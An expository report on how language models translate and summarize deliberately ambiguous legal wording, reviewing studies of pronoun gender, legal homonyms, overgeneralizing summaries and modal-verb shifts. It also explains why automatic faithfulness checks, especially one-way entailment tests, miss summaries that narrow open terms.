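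The dataset has 3,950 items in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. GPT-4 generated most of the English sentences, which people then checked and edited. People wrote the other 514. In some items, the context shows who the pronoun refers to. The researchers divided the remaining, ambiguous items into those where a stereotype might influence the translator and those where it probably would not.

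In the items that invited a stereotype, Google Translate used "he" in 75% of translations and "she" in 19%. GPT-4 used "he" in 60% and "she" in 22%. It used "one", the only form the researchers accepted as correct, in about 2.5%. This scoring is rather strict, since "One runs faster" is stiff English and many translators would prefer "they". Zahraei and Emami rejected "they" because it can also be plural, and in this sentence it would suggest that both rivals run faster than somebody else. GPT-4 used "they" in 13% of translations. Accepting it as correct would still leave the 82% in which GPT-4 chose "he" or "she". GPT-4 also chose a gender in 82% of the items without an obvious stereotype, so this tendency does not depend on a stereotype, though a stereotype affects which gender it chooses.

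GPT-4 did much better when the context contained a clue, picking the right pronoun about 89% of the time. When there was no clue, it usually guessed.

Training can change this. Zahraei and Emami further trained mBART-50, a smaller and older translation model, on 5,430 examples. Its use of a neutral pronoun on the stereotype items in their test set rose from 0.7% to 93.4%. It was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 on the items with a clue, so it had not merely learned to write "one" everywhere. It also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the training data. Its translations of ordinary text got slightly worse, which would matter to an institution that needs one model for everything.

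The study tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so its percentages may not hold for the models people use in late 2026. Its test sentences are also simpler than statutes, since they are short, follow a few patterns, and always allow a single word to keep the question open. Still, the result shows that machine translation can avoid choosing one meaning.

### What the studies of legal texts measured

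Bajčić and Golenko (2024), in *Applying Large Language Models in Legal Translation*, searched two large citation databases for research published from 2021 to early 2024 on language models in legal translation, and found little. They describe vague concepts in EU law as particularly difficult, because the Court of Justice often defines them in its case law and translators then have to find equivalents in many languages. A model given only the sentence to translate may have no indication that a court has defined one of its terms.

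Di Natale and colleagues tested the translation of legal homonyms, words with more than one legal meaning, from Italian into the German of South Tyrol, an Italian province where both languages are official. *Procedura concorsuale*, for instance, means either insolvency proceedings or a competitive examination, depending on the branch of law. Each of the 250 test sentences had enough context to settle the meaning. The prompt gave the model the right and wrong German terms as candidates, and the researchers counted how often the right one appeared in the translation.

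Reasoning generally helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly in 68.8% of cases without reasoning, 78.4% with a short reasoning phase and 87.2% with a long one. GPT-5.1 reached 86.8%. Qwen3 Plus was an exception. It fell from 73.6% without reasoning to 61.2% with a little, then rose to 82.8% with a lot. The models' explanations were often weaker than their answers. They justified terms as "more common" or more formal-sounding, although a rare term may be legally correct.

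These results don't show whether models preserve deliberate ambiguity, because every sentence in the test has a right answer. A good score requires the model to settle the meaning, as a translator should with "coke ovens" in the environmental directive, whereas an open term should stay open in translation. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 couldn't tell from the context whether to write *Mieter* (tenant) or *Bestandnehmer* (lessee), so it guessed that the less frequent word was the South Tyrolean one. It then called the other party *Vermieter* (landlord), which doesn't match. This was a failure to use legal knowledge, not a loss of deliberate ambiguity, but a model that guesses at the meaning of a homonym may well do the same with a term left open as a compromise.

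Briva-Iglesias, Dogru and Cavalheiro Camargo (2024), in *Large language models "ad referendum"*, compared two language models with Google Translate on legal texts in four language pairs. Google Translate mostly did better on automatic metrics, but professional translators, who ranked the outputs and rated their fluency and adequacy, found the language models, especially GPT-4, as good or slightly better. The study did not separately score whether translations kept open terms open. A translator might have marked down a version that closed an open term, but the ratings could not show whether this happened.

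*Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Validating Language Policy Choices*, an article by Somssich (2025), deals most directly with deliberately open wording, but it gives examples rather than measurements. EU regulations contain what the legal linguist Colin Robertson calls "empty terms", such as "competent authority", which the drafters leave vague so that each member state can fill them in. Other EU concepts, such as "self-employed person" and "long-term care", have to be broad enough to cover 27 legal systems. The nearest term in national law may be narrower, so a translator who uses it can exclude people the EU law was meant to include. Somssich thinks translators have to decide case by case whether to use the national term, and doubts that current engines understand enough of the context to do so.

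The article's clearest machine error is a mistranslation rather than a silent resolution of an open term. The EU's engine, eTranslation, rendered "predictive justice" in German with *Gerechtigkeit*, which means justice in the sense of fairness. The correct word was *Justiz*, the judicial system, because the phrase refers to software that predicts court decisions. "Justice" has both senses in English, but only the second fits this context.

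Somssich also describes how an early translation might become permanent. EU bodies often use a new term in policy papers before it appears in a law. If an engine learns from those papers, it will repeat the first translation, and translators may accept it without asking whether it suits a binding text. "Geo-blocking" first appeared in German as *geografische Sperre*, but the later regulation used *Geoblocking*. Somssich suggests that an engine might have kept the older term. This is speculation about one word, but studies Somssich cites found that translators who correct machine output often overlook terminology errors, so human revision is a weaker safeguard than official descriptions of these systems imply.

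### Newer tests

As of December 2026, no published test appears to score whether a model keeps an open term open when it translates a statute, judgment or treaty. *TransLaw* (2025) has a large dataset of Hong Kong judgments and divides the translation work among several cooperating models. It examined translation quality in general and found that models trained specially on law do not always beat general ones, and that translations get worse when the system does not retain earlier parts of the judgment.

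Two recent tests of ordinary text come somewhat closer. *M-GATE* (2026) has models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. Most of the sentences come with a written statement of the meaning that must survive, and judges score the result against it. But the second translation can restore what the first one lost. A model that translated Resolution 242 into French and back, for instance, might return an English phrase without "the", and nobody would notice that the French had favoured one reading.

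*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most leading systems translated badly. People wrote specific rules for each example, and another model checks whether a translation satisfies them. For instance, a sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record must not become a Czech sentence about two women. On a selected set of 911 texts, with the open model Gemma 4 as the checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules for 44% of the examples, GPT-5.6 Sol for 35% and Google Translate for 3%. These low figures are weak evidence about everyday translation, because the contributors deliberately looked for failures. The same method could work for open terms, with a rule that the translation must allow both readings.

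Zouhar and colleagues also gave the models the rules before they translated, which raised the average pass rate from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate rose only to 13.0%. The models could mostly avoid a problem that had been pointed out to them, but they seldom identified it themselves. If the same is true of open legal terms, which nobody has tested, a lawyer who marks those terms before translation would help much more than a general instruction to be careful.

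## What models do to open terms when they summarize

A missing phrase is a fault in a translation, but a summary has to leave things out. A one-page summary of a forty-page act will drop most of its qualifications, and many of those omissions are harmless. A summary does harm when it answers a question that the source leaves open.

Summarizing the incident-reporting clause as "Operators have duties to report incidents" omits nearly everything, but a reader can see that there is more to find out. "Operators must report incidents to the authority" keeps much more of the clause but is more misleading. Without the word "serious", a reader would conclude that a blown fuse counts, which it almost certainly doesn't, and that a near miss counts, which is an open question. Omitting "without undue delay" is less harmful, because a reader who finds no time limit will probably look for one.

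An omission closes a question when someone who has only the summary would answer yes or no, while a careful reader of the source would say that it depends. How complete the summary looks also matters. A list of three events seems complete under the heading "What you must report", but not when it follows "for example".

### Five forms

A longer version of the invented clause can show the main ways in which a summary settles an open point:

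> The operator shall notify the authority of a serious incident without undue delay, unless doing so would hinder the emergency response. Details of the incident may be published.

| Form | A summary might read | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | "Operators must report incidents." | Near misses and trivial faults count |
| Changed modal verb | "Details of the incident will be published." | Nobody has a choice about publication |
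| Standard turned into a number | "Operators must report serious incidents within 24 hours." | A report after 30 hours is late |
| Exception left out | "Operators must report serious incidents without undue delay." | The duty applies even during a rescue |
| Missing actor filled in | "The authority may publish details of the incident." | The power belongs to the authority |

The last form is an easy mistake for a well-meaning writer to make. "May be published" leaves open who may publish, perhaps because two ministries wanted the power or because the drafter used the passive out of habit. Plain-language advice favours the active voice, which requires naming who acts, so a writer who follows it has to choose a publisher.

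Changing "may" to "must" is a more serious error than changing "must" to "may". *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, instructed its annotators that "may disclose" does not support "must disclose", since permission does not imply obligation. An obligation to disclose normally does imply permission, so a summary that weakens "must" to "may" can be true and still omit the duty. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a model made the more serious error while converting a legal text into logical rules, turning a permission to close a complaint into an obligation. The error came from an early version of the prompt and did not recur with later ones.

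### Judgments and the questions they leave open

In common-law countries, a court's judgment binds later courts only on the points it had to decide, called the *holding*. A remark that wasn't necessary to the decision is an *obiter dictum*, which may persuade later courts but does not bind them. A court can also reserve a question by stating that it is not deciding it, or decide the case on narrow grounds without reaching the larger issue. For example, the Australian court that invalidated lockdown fines did so because of faults in the penalty notices, so a summary saying that it found the lockdown itself unlawful would be wrong.

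*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is a good test because the US Supreme Court explicitly stated what it was leaving open. Investigators of a series of robberies had obtained phone company records showing where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been over 127 days. Their court orders required less evidence than a warrant. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, for which police generally need a warrant.

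The Court called its decision "a narrow one". In a footnote, it held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, but said it "need not decide" whether police could obtain records for some shorter period without triggering the Fourth Amendment. It also expressed no view on tracking a phone in real time, or on "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular mast during a given period.

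A faithful summary fits in two sentences:

> Police generally need a warrant to obtain seven days or more of a phone's past location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether they need one for a shorter period, for real-time tracking or for tower dumps.

This one reports a holding that the Court did not make:

> The Court held that police need a warrant to track the location of a phone.

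It answers all three reserved questions in the phone owner's favour. A summary can also misread the footnote in the opposite direction. "Police may obtain up to six days of records without a warrant" turns a question the Court declined to answer into a permission. A model trained on thousands of rules with thresholds could easily write this, but the Court found seven days sufficient without setting it as a minimum.

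The Court also said that police can still act without a warrant in emergencies, such as the pursuit of a fleeing suspect. No emergency arose in Carpenter's case, so this is arguably a dictum, and "the Court indicated" would be safer in a summary than "the Court held". If a later judgment has answered one of the reserved questions, a summary of *Carpenter* should not attribute the answer to *Carpenter*.

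No published test appears to check whether models report reserved questions correctly. The closest is *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which gave 13 models Korean judgments and other case materials, along with statements about them that included candidate summaries, and asked whether each statement was correct. It therefore measures how well models detect errors in summaries, not how well they write them. The models were worst at detecting omissions, averaging 0.45 across all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 on statements with invented content but only 0.53 on those with something missing.

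One of the judgments held a mortgage contract void because a party had lacked the mental capacity to make it. A small Korean model accepted a summary that replaced the open standard of capacity with something like a fixed IQ threshold. GPT-4o accepted one that argued that a different outcome would be more balanced. Qwen3.5-9B accepted one that gave the right result but omitted the court's answer to the lower court and its note that the plaintiff's filing remained valid. These omissions would be the hardest problem to notice without reading the judgment, because nothing in that summary is false.

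A reserved question can also be lost before the model starts. By default, *Translating Legalese* (2023) had a model summarize the syllabus of each US Supreme Court opinion, an official digest, because the full opinions were usually too long. A point reserved in a footnote may not reach the digest. Current models can take in whole opinions, so there is now little reason to accept this risk. Models of that period often made cruder errors. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (2024), a summary of a UK Supreme Court judgment gave $2.5m as 4.5m, possibly because the model confused the figure with a "Clause 4.5" in the text. A missing reservation is harder to catch than a wrong figure, because the summary contains nothing for the reader to check against the judgment.

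### The largest study, on scientific texts

The best evidence that models broaden what they summarize comes from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarized 100 full clinical articles.

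Two experts coded every original and every summary as *generalized* or *restricted*. A text was generalized if its stated results had at least one of three features:

- A *generic*, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The present tense. In an example from Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective".
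- A recommendation, as when "OCD patients benefit from CBT" becomes advice to prescribe CBT.

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers counted a broader claim as an overgeneralization if the original had not made it, even if the claim was true. This is also the right standard for an authoritative text.

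The odds of being generalized were twice as high for the summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts. Summaries by six models differed significantly from the originals, while those by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not. The newer models mostly did worse than the older ones. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These did not differ significantly from the articles, but summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of being generalized compared with the expert summaries. Utrecht University describes this as "nearly five times as likely", which overstates the difference. If 40% of the human summaries were generalized, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 76% of the models' summaries were. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists,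 and a university press office might have generalized more.

The most surprising result concerned the instructions. One prompt simply asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference. The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. These are the numbers of summaries, out of 100 medical abstracts, that were generalized when the abstract was not:

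| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

The overall finding combines very different results. DeepSeek got much worse, LLaMA hardly changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have caused it, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also suspect that human raters reward confident and widely applicable answers during training, which would help explain why newer models did worse.

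### How much of this applies to law

The percentages should not be applied to statutes, because changes in tense seem to have driven the scores. A statute is already general and usually in the present tense, so a summary can't broaden it by switching from past to present. Peters and Chin-Yee report how often each feature appeared for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of newly generalized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Descriptions turned into recommendations, the feature closest to a changed modal verb, appeared in at most 5% of those summaries.

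The study is more relevant to judgments. A judgment, like a clinical trial, reports a conclusion about particular facts. Changing "obtaining these records was a search" to "tracking a phone is a search" generalizes that conclusion, just as changing "was effective in this study" to "is effective" does. One of the study's recommendations, to have models report results in the past tense, might therefore help with judgments, but it makes no sense for a statute.

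Dropped quantities could also matter in both science and law. When summarizing scientific texts, models often replaced a claim about a specified group with a generic one. A summary of a statute would do the same if it turned "operators with more than 50 employees" into "operators". It is unknown whether models do this as often with legal texts.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on this year's models. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, examined how people and models interpret generics. Laypeople rated generics as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. *Generics in science communication* offers this as a possible reason why models overuse generics in summaries.

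*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the closest study of rewriting itself, measured how often models changed the certainty of a claim, for instance by turning a radiologist's possible explanation into a definite one. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each original with its rewrite without labels showing which was which. Its judgements matched the average view of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator's did, although the annotators agreed with one another only weakly.

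When models rewrote individual scientific findings as news, they changed the certainty in 44% to 75% of cases, compared with 24% in news texts written by people about the same findings. Larger models were not always better, and not every current model tends to exaggerate. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases, more often raising it than lowering it. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46%, but two thirds of those changes made the claim less certain.

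Five models also summarized 500 academic abstracts. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the researchers could match to the original, and rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. The researchers had not validated this part of their method against human judgements. It also covers only claims that remained in the summary, so it could have missed caveats that the models left out entirely.

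Belem and colleagues contradict Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study on two practical points. Instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the changes in news rewriting from 64% to 42%, whereas asking for accuracy had backfired in the 2025 study. Setting the *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero made the results worse, whereas in the 2025 study it cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. The two teams measured different things with different models, so both could be right, but neither study supports a general rule for lawyers.

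This work is also difficult to apply to law because "may" has more than one meaning. It expresses doubt in "X may cause Y" but grants a power in "the authority may publish details". A model could preserve the first kind of "may" and still mishandle the second. The type of hedge can matter too. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more frequent. Legal texts contain mostly formal hedges, so they may be somewhat protected from this loss.

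### Contracts, insurance and privacy policies

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026), the largest recent test on legal wording, asked models to extract clauses, not to summarize them. Four models looked for 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts. A fifth model compared their answers with experts' annotations and rejected any answer that changed "shall" to "may" or lost an exception. When the four models had found the correct clause, the fifth still rejected 65% to 74% of answers about obligations and entitlements, but only 29% to 35% of those about dates and periods, probably because an obligation has more parts to lose.

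Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same overall failure rate, but they tended to mishandle conditions in opposite ways. Qwen3-32B dropped a condition in about 24% of its errors and added one in few, while GPT-5.2 added a condition in 21% of its errors and dropped one in few. A lawyer who knows a model's tendency can check for that error. The rates themselves are less trustworthy, because no human checked the judging model's verdicts, and its rules were so strict that an extract slightly shorter than the expert's could fail.

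Human raters may not agree on whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 passages from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec, and five law students scored how well each version kept the legal details and exceptions. Their agreement was barely better than chance (0.10, where 1 is perfect), partly because two of them were much stricter than the others. They also saw each passage without the rest of the form.

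The scoring guide itself allows a broad term to replace a narrow one. Beauchemin and colleagues explain that under Quebec law a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile". Yet their consistency rule allows a simplified text to replace "automobile" with "vehicle" as long as it does so throughout. An insured cyclist might read such a text and expect cover that the contract doesn't give.

Work on privacy policies gives the clearest examples of models adding what a text leaves out. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, asked GPT-4o about the privacy policy of the IEEE, an engineers' association. The policy lets people edit their data and unsubscribe from messages, but does not mention whether they can opt out of data collection altogether. When asked, GPT-4o said they could. It also gave a purpose for collecting location information, "improving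 relevance of communication and services offered", which the policy does not state. It did note that the policy gave no explicit purpose for collecting dates of birth. When Dewri asked only for purposes "explicitly stated" in the policy, GPT-4o left out the invented ones.

Dewri also warns that models may turn "might" and "could" into "must" and "will", or omit exceptions. The examples include a missing exception to the right to have data erased, but none shows a modal verb changing. They all come from one model and one policy, so they show that omissions happen but not how often.

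Dewri also lists the opposite behaviour as a problem. Where a policy promises "reasonable measures" or "best efforts" without defining them, a model may repeat the words without explaining them. Repeating them satisfies the legal translators' equal-ambiguity rule, but Dewri's complaint is still fair, because someone who asks for an explanation wants more than the original phrase. The model could keep "reasonable measures" and add that the policy doesn't define the term.

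Repeating a policy's vague wording can mislead readers when the wording flatters the company. In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025), 12 of 368 chatbot answers echoed a company's reassuring language, which irritated some participants. A chatbot answer quoted in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) ended with the claim that TikTok shared data mainly within the company and with "trusted partners". "Trusted" is as vague as "reasonable", but it doesn't describe anything the company must do, and in the chatbot's answer it reads like an independent assessment. "Companies that TikTok calls trusted partners" would keep the vagueness and make clear that the description is TikTok's.

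## Why standard faithfulness checks can miss the loss

Institutions now produce far more machine translation than anyone could compare with its sources by hand, so they and developers rely on automatic scores or have people mark errors in a sample. A summary that changes "without undue delay" to "within 24 hours" will fail some of these checks and pass others. A summary that changes "vehicles" to "cars" can pass nearly all of them, even with better software.

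### Checks on translations

The oldest automatic scores, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, measure how many words and short phrases an output shares with a *reference*, a version that a person wrote beforehand. Suppose the reference for a foreign incident-reporting law is the English clause used so far, "The operator shall notify the authority of a serious incident without undue delay." A translation that changes only the ending, to "within 24 hours," shares 10 of its 13 words with the reference. "Operators must report serious incidents to the authority without undue delay" keeps the legal standard but shares only 6 of its 11. Newer similarity scores, which *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) groups with these older ones, compare numerical representations of the words, so they can match synonyms.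 They would give the second translation a fairer score, but they still measure resemblance, and the 24-hour version closely resembles the reference.

*Learned* scores are trained to predict how a person would rate a translation. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained theirs on three kinds of human judgement: overall ratings, the amount of editing a translation needed, and errors that reviewers had marked. According to *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), one network converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and another calculates a quality score from them. Many later scores compare the translation directly with the source, without a reference, which researchers call *quality estimation*.

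Such a score will penalize a translation for settling an ambiguous term only if the raters noticed similar cases and marked them down. Nobody seems to have tested this on legal terms, but the evidence on gender is discouraging. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) compared gendered and neutral translations of English sentences that do not reveal a person's gender. Of the 11 quality estimation scores tested, all but the MetricX models and Mistral 7B rated the neutral translations significantly lower. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found the same with five scores, one of which came from a language model that lists errors. The neutral translations scored 94% to 99% as high as the gendered ones. A correction introduced in *FairQE*, in which a language model compares feminine, masculine and neutral variants of each translation, narrowed the gap but did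 not close it.

The gaps are small, and neutral translations often need unusual wording, so the lower scores may reflect the wording and not the missing gender. That would still be a problem for legal translation. The Spanish *de territorios* in Resolution 242 was also less idiomatic than the version that replaced it, so the replacement would probably have scored higher. Even small gaps matter because developers use these scores to filter training data and choose among candidate translations. If two candidates are otherwise equally good, the one that settles the term will score higher and be chosen.

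Human reviewers often use an error typology, most commonly the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They assign each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission or addition, and deduct more points for more serious errors. A translation that settles an ambiguous term fits a category that *Detecting over/under-translation errors for determining adequacy in human translations* (2021) calls *over-translation*, in which the translation carries more information than the source. MQM can therefore record the loss, unlike most automatic scores. But the reviewer has to notice it first, and the four translations of the insurance course each read well until an editor compared them. Even a reviewer who noticed a missing article in a Security Council resolution might mark it as minor.

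### Checks on summaries

A forty-page act can have many good summaries, so a single reference summary is of limited use. Most newer checks compare the summary with the source instead. Some turn key phrases of the summary into questions, answer them from the source and see whether the answers match the summary. For the 24-hour summary, the question might be how soon the operator must report. The source gives no number of hours, so the check should find a mismatch.

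The largest family of checks uses entailment. A source entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation where the source is true. Developers train models to sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neither. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes SummaC (2022) and other checks as testing whether the source supports each sentence of the summary. SummaC splits both texts into sentences, scores the pairs, and finds the best support for each summary sentence. AlignScore (2023) uses one model trained on several related tasks and compares each summary sentence with chunks of the source longer than a sentence.

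Later checks mostly change the size of the pieces of text they compare. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which the paper calls the state of the art. This model compares each summary sentence with the whole source and outputs yes or no. The summary's score is the share of sentences that get a yes. *SAUCE* (2026) extracts individual facts before testing for entailment.

Researchers also use general-purpose language models as judges. A rubric in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) puts the same test into words, defining a consistent summary as one that "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document". Judges are flexible because anyone can rewrite the rubric, but *SAUCE* warns that they often overlook detailed contradictions when a summary reads fluently.

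A perfect entailment check would catch all five faults in the summaries of the longer incident-reporting clause, because each summary states something the clause does not entail. This is a good result for a test that was not designed for open terms. Real checks will do worse, especially on long texts. If the exception for rescues were in a different article, a check that matches single sentences could mark the duty as fully supported without comparing it with the exception.

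### Why "No cars may enter" passes

Suppose a model summarizes the park rule "No vehicles may enter" as "No cars may enter". Every car is a vehicle, so the source entails the summary. A *one-way check*, which tests only whether the output follows from the source, has to pass this summary, and under the judge's rubric it deserves full marks. But someone who has read only the summary will think that bicycles and motorcycles are allowed, when the original rule leaves the question of bicycles open and clearly bans motorcycles.

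Readers of the summary infer that bicycles may enter, because they assume that a writer who meant all vehicles would have written "vehicles". Entailment covers only what must be true if the sentence is true, so it leaves out even natural inferences like this one.

The problem is much wider than parks. Linguists describe it in terms of *monotonicity*, the effect of replacing a term with a broader or narrower one. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, give the example "All workers joined for a French dinner." It follows that all workers joined for a dinner, so "French dinner" is in an *upward* position, where a broader term may replace it. It also follows that all new workers joined for a French dinner, so "workers" is in a *downward* position, where a narrower term may replace it. For a narrow term *N* and a broader term *B*:

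- In an upward position, the sentence with *N* entails the sentence with *B*.
- In a downward position, the sentence with *B* entails the sentence with *N*.

An output that narrows an open term replaces *B* with *N*. A one-way check therefore rejects the change in an upward position and passes it in a downward one. If a law requires drivers to carry "proof of identity", a summary that changes this to "a passport" fails, because a driver could comply with the law by carrying something else. If a law prohibits vehicles, a summary that describes it as a ban on cars passes, because a ban on vehicles covers cars.

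Downward positions are common in legislation. Yanaka and colleagues list "no", "prohibit", "prohibition", "every", "if", "unless", "except" and "without" among the words that create them. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) quotes Bill MacCartney, who developed a logic for such inferences, as saying that non-upward constructions are "surprisingly widespread".

The incident-reporting clause has two ambiguous phrases that a summary could make specific and still pass a one-way check. The duty to notify the authority of "a serious incident" covers every serious incident, so it entails the narrower statement "Operators must report serious incidents that injure someone." That summary would pass, but its reader would conclude that nobody has to report a near miss. The clause also requires operators to report "without undue delay." A delay of a year is surely undue, so the clause entails that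 operators must report within a year. The check would catch a deadline that is sometimes too strict, but it would pass a summary with this absurdly lenient one, which an operator might take as permission to wait eleven months.

In the study of commercial contracts described earlier, Qwen3-32B tended to drop conditions and GPT-5.2 tended to add them. A one-way check should reject a summary that drops a condition from a duty, because that makes the duty broader, but it would pass a summary that adds one, because that makes the duty narrower. Someone who compared the two models with such a check could easily conclude that GPT-5.2 was safer for summarizing obligations, but only because the check had missed the conditions it added.

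An unreliable checker might reject "No cars may enter" by accident. Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on a standard collection of entailment examples and found that it was right on 82.7% of upward inferences but only 22.8% of downward ones. The collection contained only 77 downward examples, and adding many more raised accuracy on downward inferences to 70.3%. A model that confused the two directions might also accept "No vehicles may enter" as a summary of "No cars may enter", which would misstate the law.

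Newer models seem to handle this better. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) found that language models acquire a general notion of monotonicity, which they use to predict where words such as "any" and "ever" can occur. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested seven fairly small models on simple negation, such as whether "John did not visit" a place contradicts the claim that he visited it. Three were right more than 85% of the time on every test, while the other four fell below 60% when the two sentences described different events. None of these tests involved narrowing a legal term. But as checkers get better at logic, they should pass "No cars may enter" more consistently, because it follows from the rule.

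### Checking in both directions

An obvious repair is to test whether the source also follows from the output. "No cars may enter" does not entail "No vehicles may enter", so it would fail this *two-way check*. The table shows what happens to several outputs:

| Source | Output | Source entails output | Output entails source | Reader's likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicles may enter | No cars may enter | Yes | No | Motorcycles may enter |
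| Notify without undue delay | Notify within 24 hours | No | No | A report after 30 hours is always late |
| Notify without undue delay | Notify within a year | Yes | No | Eleven months is soon enough |
| Notify without undue delay; details may be published | Notify without undue delay | Yes | No | Probably none |

For translations, the two-way check is an improvement. A translation should carry over all of the source's content, so a failure in either direction is worth examining. The check also catches a translation that weakens "must" to "may". However, the checker still has to detect small differences, which Mo and colleagues found that standard entailment models often miss.

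The repair rejects almost every summary, because any summary that omits something gets a yes followed by a no. A summary that leaves out the sentence on publication has the same pattern as the one about cars in the table, even though leaving that sentence out is acceptable.

*Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a similarity score that rewarded completeness too heavily. The score was trained to favor texts that keep nearly all the facts of the original, then tested on 1,600 summaries of news articles that experts had rated for consistency with the source. Its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.020, compared with an already low 0.206 for the model before this training. The score is not an entailment check, but a two-way entailment check would have the same problem.

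A more careful version would apply the second direction only to the parts of the source that the summary covers. It would reject the sentence about cars after comparing it with the rule about vehicles, but ignore the missing sentence on publication. This seems worth trying, but it would still reject "Operators have duties to report incidents", which leaves out a lot but misleads few readers. Whether an omission misleads depends on what readers infer from it, and finding that out requires asking about particular cases, such as the motorcycle or the near miss.

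### When the reference has already settled the term

Scores that use a reference translation have a further weakness, because the reference translator may have already resolved the ambiguity. For example, the official French text of Resolution 242 calls for *retrait des forces armées israéliennes des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit*. A machine translation with the cautious *de territoires* would match 11 of these 12 words, missing only the disputed one. A translation with *des territoires* would match all 12 and get a perfect score, though most readers think this wording favours one side of the dispute.

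The same thing can happen with COMET, which compares the translation with both the reference and the source. This risk is particularly relevant in law, because official translations are the most convenient references and often come from one negotiated draft. A high score then shows mainly that the machine made the same choices as the official translator. Using several independent translations as references would help, since the translators might disagree about an open term, and BLEU accepts multiple references. However, old treaties may not have several independent translations.

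### When the checker reads the source in only one way

The two-way check works only if the checker treats the source as ambiguous. Suppose the earlier sentence "The authority may attach a condition to the permit, but it expires after two years" is translated into French with *elle expire*, which means that the condition expires. If the checker also reads "it" as the condition, the source and the translation entail each other, so the translation passes. If the checker reads "it" as the permit, it rejects this translation but passes *il expire*, which keeps only the permit reading. In both cases, the checker does not report that the English has two readings.

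A check is most likely to miss lost ambiguity when the same model, or a closely related one, both translates the text and checks the translation. If the model habitually picks one reading of an ambiguous phrase, as models often did in the Chinese translation tests, it will accept a translation that keeps only that reading.

Standard entailment models give each pair of sentences a single label, so they cannot report that the right label depends on how a sentence is read, even if they detect it. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs in which linguists gave each pair every label that fits some reasonable reading. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts the claim that they are not a couple if they are married to each other, but not if each is married to somebody else. About 35%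 of the pairs had more than one label.

Nine crowdworkers labeled each ambiguous sentence pair and hardly agreed on a single label (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.67 after the researchers rewrote the sentences to spell out each reading. The workers also accepted the true readings as possible 96.7% of the time. Much of the apparent inconsistency among human checkers may therefore come from ambiguity in the text.

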